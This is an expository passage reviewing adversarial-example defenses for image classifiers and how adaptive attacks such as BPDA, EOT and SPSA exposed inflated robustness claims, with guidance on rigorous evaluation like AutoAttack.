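Buckman and colleagues had already collected evidence that LS-PGA missed many adversarial examples, just as direct attacks had on networks trained with single-step attacks. LS-PGA had full access to the encoded network and left its accuracy at 79%. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary minimax-trained network and then fed to the encoded one lowered its accuracy to about 67%. The gap was wider with 64 levels instead of 16, where accuracy was 69.37% under LS-PGA and 51.82% under transfer.

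The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* reports an even clearer case on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers. Under direct attack, the encoded network scored 94.77% and the plain minimax-trained network scored 59.63%. Under transferred examples, they scored 48.67% and 46.77%. The encoding's lead shrank from 35 points to 2 when the attack no longer had to pass a gradient through the encoding.

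### Randomness inside the network

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) also started from the minimax objective, but treated it as a zero-sum game. The best strategy in such games, as in rock-paper-scissors, is usually random, so they argued that a defender should randomize the network. This is a reason to consider random defenses in general, but not a reason to think any particular one is good, and their method does not solve the game.

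The method works on a network that someone has already trained, so it costs no training at all. In each layer, it turns the activations h (the outputs of the layer's units) into probabilities and then draws r units at random, with replacement:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|} \qquad\qquad h_j \;\rightarrow\; \begin{cases} \dfrac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^{r}} & \text{if drawn at least once} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

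The denominator is the probability that the unit survives, so dividing by it keeps each unit's average output the same. Suppose a layer has activations of 6, 3 and 1, and r is 3. The units survive with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%. When the weakest unit survives, the method multiplies its activation by 3.7.

To attack a random defense, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye had developed earlier with other researchers. It aims at the average output over all the random draws t, and it can do so because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

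$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

In an invented example, the average slope for one pixel value is 0.1, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, the average of ten draws 74%, and the average of a hundred 98%. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Athalye and colleagues also tried a rule that favored the defense, counting an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and accuracy still stayed below 10%.

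The two papers give slightly different accounts of the original tests. Athalye and colleagues write that the tests used only single gradient steps. Dhillon and colleagues did rely mainly on FGSM, a single-step attack, but they averaged gradients over random draws and also plotted results for an iterative attack. A numerical fault may explain why their attacks were too weak. The defense divides by a survival probability that can be almost 0, which made gradients explode until Athalye and colleagues corrected for it.

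Dhillon and colleagues also compared their method with a mild form of adversarial training, in which only 20% of the training images were adversarial and each pixel changed by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. Adding pruning to the network trained this way raised its accuracy by 7.8 points when pixels could change by up to 16 and by 7.9 points at 32, two and four times the usual limit of 8.

Cihang Xie and colleagues put the randomness in front of the network instead. Their defense rescales a 299-by-299 ImageNet picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 background. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each picture. Their strongest attack was optimized against a small, fixed set of these versions, and it reduced accuracy to 32.8% on the images that the network had originally classified correctly. They considered an attack on many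 more versions "computationally impossible".

EOT draws a few new samples from the 12,528 versions at each step, so the perturbation can't overfit to any fixed set. This reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, again with the ten-out-of-ten rule. In any case, Athalye and colleagues object to treating computing effort as robustness. If two defenses have the same adversarial examples, they do not count one as more robust because finding an example takes ten seconds instead of one.

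### Transforming the image before classifying it

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to remove the perturbation from a picture before passing it to the network. They tested five transformations on ImageNet: averaging predictions over 30 random crops, reducing each color value to 3 bits, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the picture. Total variance minimization discards a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces each part of the picture with a similar small patch from a library of a million patches taken from clean photographs.

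The attacker still influences which patches quilting selects, even though the final picture contains no pixel that the attacker has touched.

Under DeepFool, a multi-step attack that moves inputs toward the nearest boundary between classes, the transformations appeared far more robust than adversarial training. A combination of three kept 51.51% accuracy, compared with 1.84% for the ensemble-trained network of Tramèr and colleagues. The ensemble-trained network did better under single-step FGSM, which resembled the attack used in its training, keeping 69.15% compared with 49.52% for the best single transformation.

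The attacker had full knowledge of the ensemble-trained network, but when attacking the transformation defense, it did not know that its images would be altered. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this favored their defense, but argued that the best transformations would also be hard to beat for an attacker who knew about them, because these transformations are random and have no usable gradient. They listed it as a disadvantage of adversarial training that the resulting network is differentiable and therefore open to gradient attacks. By this reasoning, a defense is better when the available attacks don't work on it, whether or not adversarial examples exist.

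A transformation that preserves the content of a picture also provides its own BPDA substitute. If g(x) looks almost the same as x, then its slope is roughly 1, and the attacker can treat it as doing nothing on the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attack on JPEG compression, for example, compresses the current image, computes the network's gradient at the compressed version, and applies the resulting step to the uncompressed one. The same approach beat bit reduction, EOT beat random cropping, and EOT combined with BPDA beat the two rebuilding methods.

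The strongest of these defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy when the perturbation was 1% as large as the image, measured by Euclidean length. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then reduced accuracy to 0% with an attack that produced the chosen wrong label on every image. This refutes the claim that an informed attacker would struggle. The narrower claim about an uninformed attacker may still hold, since they note that quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

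### Cleaning the image with a generative model

PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, is based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 to search within the budget for a more probable version of the input, which the classifier then labels. They reported 46% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 with an ordinary classifier, close to what minimax training achieves. They argued that attacking the whole system was infeasible because the cleaning procedure involves so many successive calculations that its gradient vanishes, and because computing that gradient would take too long.

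BPDA needs the output of the cleaning procedure but not its gradient, so neither difficulty affects it. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of a minimax-trained network did not make the network more robust.

Defense-GAN uses a different generative model for the same purpose. Its generator turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of a handwritten digit. The defense runs gradient descent to find the z whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture. The paper's own attack computed gradients through the entire descent. Even with no limit on how much it could change the input, the attack fooled the weakest version of the defense only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5% of the time.

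The remedy that Athalye and colleagues propose here is reparameterization. Call the cleaning step g. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, and searches over the inputs to h instead of over images:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \text{ for all } z$$

The defended network then gives f(h(z)), and its gradient no longer passes through the cleaning step. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as h, because a picture that the generator has produced is its own closest match. The attack solves

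$$\min_z\; \left\lVert G(z) - x \right\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated digit close to the original x, and the second falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them. The attack took 50,000 steps and less than a minute per image, and it succeeded every time. The average change was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended network, so restricting the attacker to plausible digits provided little protection.

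But the attack failed against the real Defense-GAN. The descent only approximates the closest picture, and its errors moved the adversarial digits away from where the attacker had put them. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%, the only partial break among the seven. It is unclear how much of the 55% would survive more effort, but the descent's inaccuracy protected those images, rather than the principle behind the defense.

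### The two claims that held

Minimax training kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The attacks succeeded no more often than Mądry and colleagues had said they would. Athalye and colleagues also judged that the original evaluation included all the checks that would have revealed obfuscated gradients.

Cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and colleagues, is a related method that needs less computation than minimax training. It trains one network, makes adversarial examples on it with a multi-step attack, and adds those to the training data of a second network, which otherwise faces only single-step attacks. Its robustness claim held up because it was modest. Na and colleagues tested their network with a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner and reported about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, half the usual one. Minimax training kept over 70% at that budget.

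Their paper would have ranked near the bottom by claimed robustness. But at the same budget of 0.015, the better attacks reduced stochastic activation pruning to 9% accuracy and thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 1%.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make researchers suspect their attack. In each case, a working attack would have produced the opposite.

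1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack has more chances to find a bad input, so it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with a different one.
4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples for images on which the gradient attack finds none.
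5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate, although it permits every change that the smaller budget did, and more.

Thermometer encoding clearly showed the second sign and faintly showed the first. With ordinary training, the encoded network kept 48.50% accuracy under a one-step attack and 50.50% under a seven-step attack. Defense-GAN showed the third sign.

The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality also showed the third sign, and it illustrates why adaptive attack results need caution. Xingjun Ma and colleagues had found that adversarial examples lie at unusual distances from their nearest neighbors inside the network. They argued that a detector based on this finding would be hard to evade, though they did not propose it as a defense. To test the argument, they added a penalty for unusual distances to a standard attack with no limit on perturbation size, and the attack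 succeeded 0% of the time.

The penalty was at fault because its gradient is computed for the current nearest neighbors, which change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues dropped the penalty, ignored the detector, and looked for images that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images. This attack did far better than the one designed for the detector, so knowing about a defense helps an attacker only if the resulting attack can be optimized.

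Authors and reviewers still overlook evidence of this kind. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense whose own figures showed that the evaluation was wrong. Changing one line of code reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

### Why passing the list proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case. Many later papers still used them as a checklist and concluded that if a defense showed none of the signs, its score was not due to obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight such papers and gives a counterexample.

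The counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much to add. The paper that introduced the method reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues combined it with a fast form of adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked the result using ten PGD steps and five random restarts. They repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 noisy gradients at each step.

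| Network, budget 4/255 | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 50.94% | not needed |
| With noise in the weights | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add almost 10 points but actually subtracted more than 6. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, across two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise.

The five signs detect attacks that fail badly, but here the noise only weakened the attack. On the network in the table, PGD still beat a single gradient step by more than 10 points, so the first sign was absent. PGD nevertheless overstated the network's accuracy by at least 16 points, which was enough to rank the wrong network first.

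One weakness of the counterexample is that Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper's claim that the defense passes the checklist, and did not run all five checks on their own ImageNet networks. Their main result does not depend on those checks, because the gain from the noise disappeared under a better attack. They recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case of obfuscated gradients.

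## 2018: too few attack steps and other mismatched budgets

An attack can have usable gradients and still miss most adversarial examples if it runs for too few steps. The best-known case is adversarial logit pairing, which briefly had the highest published score against white-box attacks on ImageNet in 2018.

### Adversarial logit pairing

At the start of 2018, nobody had shown that minimax training worked on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with PGD. They then added a penalty for giving an image and its attacked version different logits (raw class scores):

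$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\left(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde x_i)\right)$$

Here J is the loss on the mixed batch, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of image xᵢ, f gives the logits, D measures the distance between them, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If xᵢ shows a cat, the network learns from ordinary adversarial training to label both xᵢ and x̃ᵢ as cats. With the penalty, it also learns to give the two images similar logits, and so to treat x̃ᵢ as resembling that particular cat.

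| Training on ImageNet | Accuracy, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% |
| Earlier adversarial training by Kurakin and others | 1.5% |
| Equal mix of clean and PGD images | 3.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% |

Engstrom and colleagues list the 1.5% as the score of minimax training, but the method in this table closest to minimax training is mixed training, at 3.9%. The attacks used to get these figures took at most ten steps. Logit pairing also took a lot of computation, since every batch required a multi-step attack. Training ran for about six days on 53 graphics processors.

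Engstrom and colleagues pointed out two departures from the minimax objective. That objective counts only the worst-case loss, while logit pairing also counts the loss on clean images. In the version they analyzed, attacked images entered training only through the penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\left(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

A network can make this small by becoming robust, or by keeping the training attack from finding a δ that changes the logits much. Networks trained against single-gradient-step attacks had weakened the training attack in a similar way.

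Logit pairing also chose δ differently, by pushing the image toward a wrong class y′ picked in advance:

$$\text{minimax: } \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\quad \text{logit pairing: } \min_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y')$$

The network might therefore be trained against attacks that try to get a cat classified as a teapot, when getting it classified as a similar animal would take a smaller change to the image. Kannan and colleagues cited Athalye and colleagues' advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice did not apply to training or to showing that a defense is secure.

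### From 20 steps to 1,000

The evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues released ran PGD for 20 steps by default. When Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100, accuracy fell sharply. They then ran their own version of PGD with the same perturbation budget until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network also scored roughly 0% at this budget, so logit pairing had only increased the number of steps the attack needed to succeed.

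In plots of the loss around individual test images, logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the loss surface bumpier, which may explain why gradient attacks needed more steps to reach an adversarial example.

The 27.9% and the 0.6% come from different networks. The 27.9% was for InceptionV3. According to the code repository *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the broken network was a ResNet-50 that worked on 64-by-64-pixel images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that the attack succeeded but said they had obtained their published numbers with other models, which they had not released, so outsiders could not check the 27.9% directly. There is still little reason to trust it, because the original tests stopped at ten steps and even 20 were far too few for the released network.

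The baseline was weak as well. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-101 only on attacked images, with 30 PGD steps per batch. It kept 49.7% accuracy under ten-step targeted attacks at the same budget, compared with 3.9% for the mixed training and 27.9% for logit pairing. A larger ResNet-152 kept 52.5% under the same attacks and 39.2% after 2,000 steps. The networks and implementations differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of logit pairing. Extra computation probably does not explain the difference, since the ResNet-101 took about 4,900 processor-hours and logit pairing took about 7,600 on slower processors.

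### The fast variants

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* also introduced two methods that really are cheap, because they use no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, which usually belong to different classes:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} D\left(f(x_i),\, f(x_{i+m/2})\right)$$

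Logit squeezing penalizes large logits and, like clean logit pairing, adds random noise to the training images. Kannan and colleagues had included clean logit pairing as a control and were surprised by how well it did. They hoped such methods would lead to "essentially free" defenses. Under white-box PGD, logit squeezing scored 86.4% on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for mixed adversarial training. On SVHN, the street-number dataset, clean logit pairing scored 39.1% and mixed training 44.4%.

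It is hard to see why these penalties should make a network robust. Neither one involves the neighborhood of an image, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the predicted label.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own logit-pairing models, because nobody had released the originals, and tested them with increasingly strong attacks on 1,000 test images. The default attack took 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. A stronger attack took 200 and 400 larger steps, respectively. The strongest repeated that attack from 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets.

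| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | More and larger steps | Many restarts as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Minimax | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Minimax | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
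| Tiny ImageNet | Minimax, targeted | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing scored 11 points higher than minimax training under the default attack but 5 points lower under the strongest. The released logit-pairing network went from 6 points ahead of minimax training to 13 behind. Clean logit pairing's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 4.1% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the fast methods only made adversarial examples harder to find, by filling the loss surface with local peaks where PGD gets stuck.

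Adversarial logit pairing did somewhat better. Under the strongest attack, the best network that used it beat the best one without it by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.4 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to targeted minimax training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. The smaller gains could be chance, since the tests used only 1,000 images. Adding the penalty to full minimax training on MNIST lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gains reflected real robustness or a milder form of the same distortion.

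The method may be more useful against accidental changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) found that it cut one measure of instability under noise, blur and weather effects by 41% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Attacks that use no gradients

If the gradient at an image is misleading, an attacker can estimate a slope from the network's outputs at points farther away. Uesato and colleagues did this with an older optimization method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It draws a random vector v with an entry of +1 or −1 for every pixel value, then measures the loss on both sides of the image:

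$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+cv) - L(x-cv)}{2c}\; v$$

The attack averages this estimate over many random vectors and takes a step. In the earlier one-pixel example, the label flips at 0.40, but a small bump makes the gradient at 0.50 point away from 0.40. With c = 0.05, SPSA compares the loss at 0.45 and 0.55. If those losses are 0.30 and 0.10, the estimated slope is −2, so the attack moves left, toward 0.40.

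SPSA lowered the accuracy of a JPEG-compression defense on ImageNet from 15% to 0%, although compression has no useful gradient. It also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10%. Against minimax training, SPSA left 51% accuracy and PGD left 47%. SPSA should be the weaker attack here because it has less information.

SPSA needs orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack, and each query to PixelDefend also required a slow cleaning procedure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples.

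A gradient-free attack can also overestimate robustness. On MNIST, one run of SPSA left the logit-squeezing model with 54.1% accuracy. This was 16 points below the result of default PGD, which is good evidence that PGD was failing, but 49 points above the result of PGD with many restarts. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a more effective search that changes random square patches of the image. On MNIST, a single run reduced accuracy to 2.6% for logit squeezing and 6.1% for clean logit pairing. It used at most 20,000 queries per image, while the strongest PGD attack had allowed 2 million gradient steps. On the CIFAR-10 logit-squeezing network, however, PGD with restarts was stronger, leaving 1.7% accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

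### How attack budgets mislead

A comparison can be unfair even when every model faces the same attack budget, because too few steps can inflate one model's accuracy more than another's. On Tiny ImageNet, a ten-step attack overstated the minimax network's accuracy by at least 9 points and the logit-pairing network's by at least 28. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that "robust accuracy" commonly means accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps. Under that definition, a defense can raise its robust accuracy just by making the attack need more steps.

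Step size matters as well as the number of steps. An attack that takes K steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most Kα. With a budget of ε, the permitted range is 2ε wide, so an attack that starts at one edge needs Kα ≥ 2ε to reach the other. The default CIFAR-10 attack of Mosbach and colleagues took ten steps of 2 levels each, so it could move a pixel value by at most 20 levels in a range 32 levels wide. Attacks with smaller steps also get stuck more easily at local peaks in the loss.

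Researchers still make this mistake. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which studies classifiers for network-security data, PGD had looked weaker than a single gradient step. Tests of five step sizes showed that the conventional choice, 0.01, was the worst. Ten such steps cover only a third of a budget of 0.30, which a single-step attack uses in full. (The paper blames small budgets instead, but there ten steps are more than enough to reach the limit.)

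Restarts matter most when only a few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If one start in a thousand works, a single run succeeds 0.1% of the time, 100 runs succeed about 10% of the time, and 10,000 runs almost always succeed. Mosbach and colleagues saw this pattern for some images when they plotted the final losses from 10,000 attack runs on a model trained with clean logit pairing. But extra restarts don't always change a ranking. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised attack success on every model but didn't change which of two network designs was more fragile.

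The loss an attack optimizes can also match its goal poorly. In the earlier example, the change with the higher loss left "cat" as the top class. Uesato and colleagues instead used the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit and is negative exactly when the network is wrong. In that example, the margin is about 1.79 for the change that fails and −0.08 for the one that fools the network, so an attack that lowers the margin would favor the second change.

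Scores at different perturbation budgets aren't comparable either. Uesato and colleagues tested ImageNet defenses at 2/255, an eighth of the budget for logit pairing. Mosbach and colleagues used 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual limit, which helps explain why minimax training kept only 6.7% accuracy there. Scores also depend on how the perturbation is measured. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against limits on each pixel, but *Square Attack* reports its accuracy under a Euclidean limit of 2.5. PGD left 69.2% accuracy with one start and 36.0% with 100, while the square-patch search left 2.4%. Minimax training had not made the network robust to this different threat, and PGD gave a badly inflated score.

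Targeted attacks give higher accuracy figures when the target is a distant class, but they can occasionally find examples that an untargeted attack misses, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both. The effect of targeted attacks during training is less clear. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet, untargeted training kept 17.9% accuracy and targeted training 9.4% when half the training images were adversarial. When all of them were adversarial, targeted training kept 16.3% and untargeted training 12.5%, though the untargeted network had only 19.6% accuracy on clean images.

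The most misleading comparisons use a stronger attack on the baseline than on the new method. PixelDefend scored 75% on single-step examples made on an undefended network, while minimax training scored 47% against multi-step attacks with full access to the model. The winner of the 2017 defense contest, a network that removes perturbations before classification, also scored 75% at a budget of 2/255, on examples made without using that network. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. A related error is to compare a new defense with an older defense's original score after a better attack has lowered that score. Carlini and colleagues say that if later work cuts a claimed 99% to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

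### Checking that an attack has converged

The basic check is to plot accuracy against the number of attack steps. If the curve is still falling at the last step, the evaluation stopped too early. Once the curve looks flat, Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, they expect white-box attacks with steps of size 1 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defense needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a threat model rarely justifies stopping at 100.

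Xie and colleagues published such a curve for their best network, a minimax-trained ResNet-152 with extra layers that smooth its internal features. Accuracy was 55.7% after 10 attack steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000, with little change over the last thousand steps. Even for a network that withstood the attack fairly well, the ten-step score was 13 points too high.

Long attacks take a lot of compute, so researchers still shorten them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* cut its attacks from 100 steps to 40 and used a quarter of the test images, on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early and robust ones rarely fail later. The shorter attack is reasonable for networks whose curves flatten early, but it would have hidden the weakness of adversarial logit pairing. Testing fewer images is less of a problem, because it adds random error of about a point without favoring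 either model.

A flat curve shows only that one attack, with one set of settings, has stopped improving. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) defended logit squeezing as a replacement for adversarial training, partly because accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network leveled off after nine random restarts. Mosbach and colleagues used different training settings, so their results do not directly refute the claim. But in their tests, more and larger steps cut accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0% before any restarts, and a plot of accuracy against restarts alone would not reveal a step size that was too small. Carlini and colleagues suggest also varying the step size, using at least ten random starts, and plotting the loss over time for individual images.

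The software can also discard a successful attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the attack's last image, even when an earlier one had fooled the network. Checking every image the attack produces and keeping any that succeeds fixes this.

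## 2019 to 2022: evaluation rules, standard attack suites and their limits

By early 2019, many published defenses had failed because of the same few mistakes. That February, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defenses. The group included people who had proposed defenses, such as Mądry, Papernot, Goodfellow and Kurakin, and people who had broken them. Every item on their checklist would have exposed a flaw in at least one real evaluation.

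"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" warns against following its checklist mechanically. Some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item, while the minimax-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues do not. The adaptive attack matters most. People who have worked hard on a defense easily believe in it when standard attacks fail, so they have to try to beat it themselves.

Carlini and colleagues saw no point in studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors, and they now asked researchers to stop citing that study to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

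The guidelines also ask researchers to release their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them. Outside checks were rare, with about one re-evaluation paper for every ten defense papers.

### Scoring each input by its best attack

When an evaluation uses several attacks, there are two ways to combine them. Let c(x, a) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. For n images, the two scores are

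$$\text{per input: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{a} c(x,a) \qquad\qquad \text{lowest average: } \min_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(x,a)$$

Researchers can compute a defense's robust accuracy against several attacks in two ways. The per-input score uses the best attack for each image. The other score uses whichever single attack does best overall, so it can never be lower than the per-input score. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-input score because a real attacker can try every attack on an image and keep whichever one works.

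In an invented example, two attacks run on five images:

| | Attack 1 fools it on | Attack 2 fools it on | Lowest average | Per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Images 1, 2 and 3 | Images 1 and 2 | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | Images 1 and 2 | Images 3 and 4 | 60% | 20% |

Model B's lowest average is 20 points higher than model A's, but an attacker who can use both attacks fools model B on four of the five images and model A on three.

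### Thirteen defenses with inadequate adaptive attacks

Evaluation habits improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all thirteen with already well-known techniques. The designers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

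One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and two units output 4.00 and 3.99, only the first gets through. If a tiny change to the image then raises the second output to 4.01, the first drops to zero and the next layer receives a very different signal. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless, and they reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version with adversarial training.

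They had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. They had also transferred adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. But they had not tried an attack that queries the defended network directly.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the k-WTA network's loss near some test images and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the stretch around the image, so an attack needs the average slope over a wider area. They estimated that slope from 20,000 random perturbations, and 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. A network of the same type with plain minimax training keeps over 40%, so k-WTA made adversarial training worse.

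Another defense, Ensemble Diversity, trains several networks together and rewards differences in their predictions for the wrong classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to beat an adversarially trained network, by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02. Its designers had used many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical. Each of the three took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, which is only enough to cross half of the permitted range.

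Tramèr and colleagues tested the ensemble at a budget of 0.01, where its claimed accuracy was 48.4%, and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

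The other attack starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the network, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original image. This attack was not available when the defense first appeared, but the designers could have found that accuracy was at most 7% by running PGD with better settings.

Asymmetrical adversarial training looked much stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. It uses adversarial examples to train a separate detector for each class. One version picks the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If a picture of a cat scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", an attack that changes these scores to 7 and 5 has increased its loss as intended, but the answer is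 still "cat".

Tramèr and colleagues took each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the highest other score. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is less than full minimax training achieves. The earlier loss had not matched the attacker's goal, even though the gradients were usable.

Mixup Inference blends each input with random other images before classifying it. The paper overestimated the defense's robustness because its adaptive attack averaged the results of several weak attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every attack step, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network kept under attack without the defense.

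In a defense based on error-correcting codes, the way the software took logarithms made gradients numerically unstable. Removing that step and strengthening the attack reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5%. The original paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. It nevertheless cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

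### AutoAttack

Some of these failures came from poor attack settings, which software can choose automatically. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack for this purpose and described it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It has four parts:

1. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the standard cross-entropy loss.
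2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

The first three take 100 steps per run. The user doesn't have to tune anything, because the same settings apply to every model and dataset.

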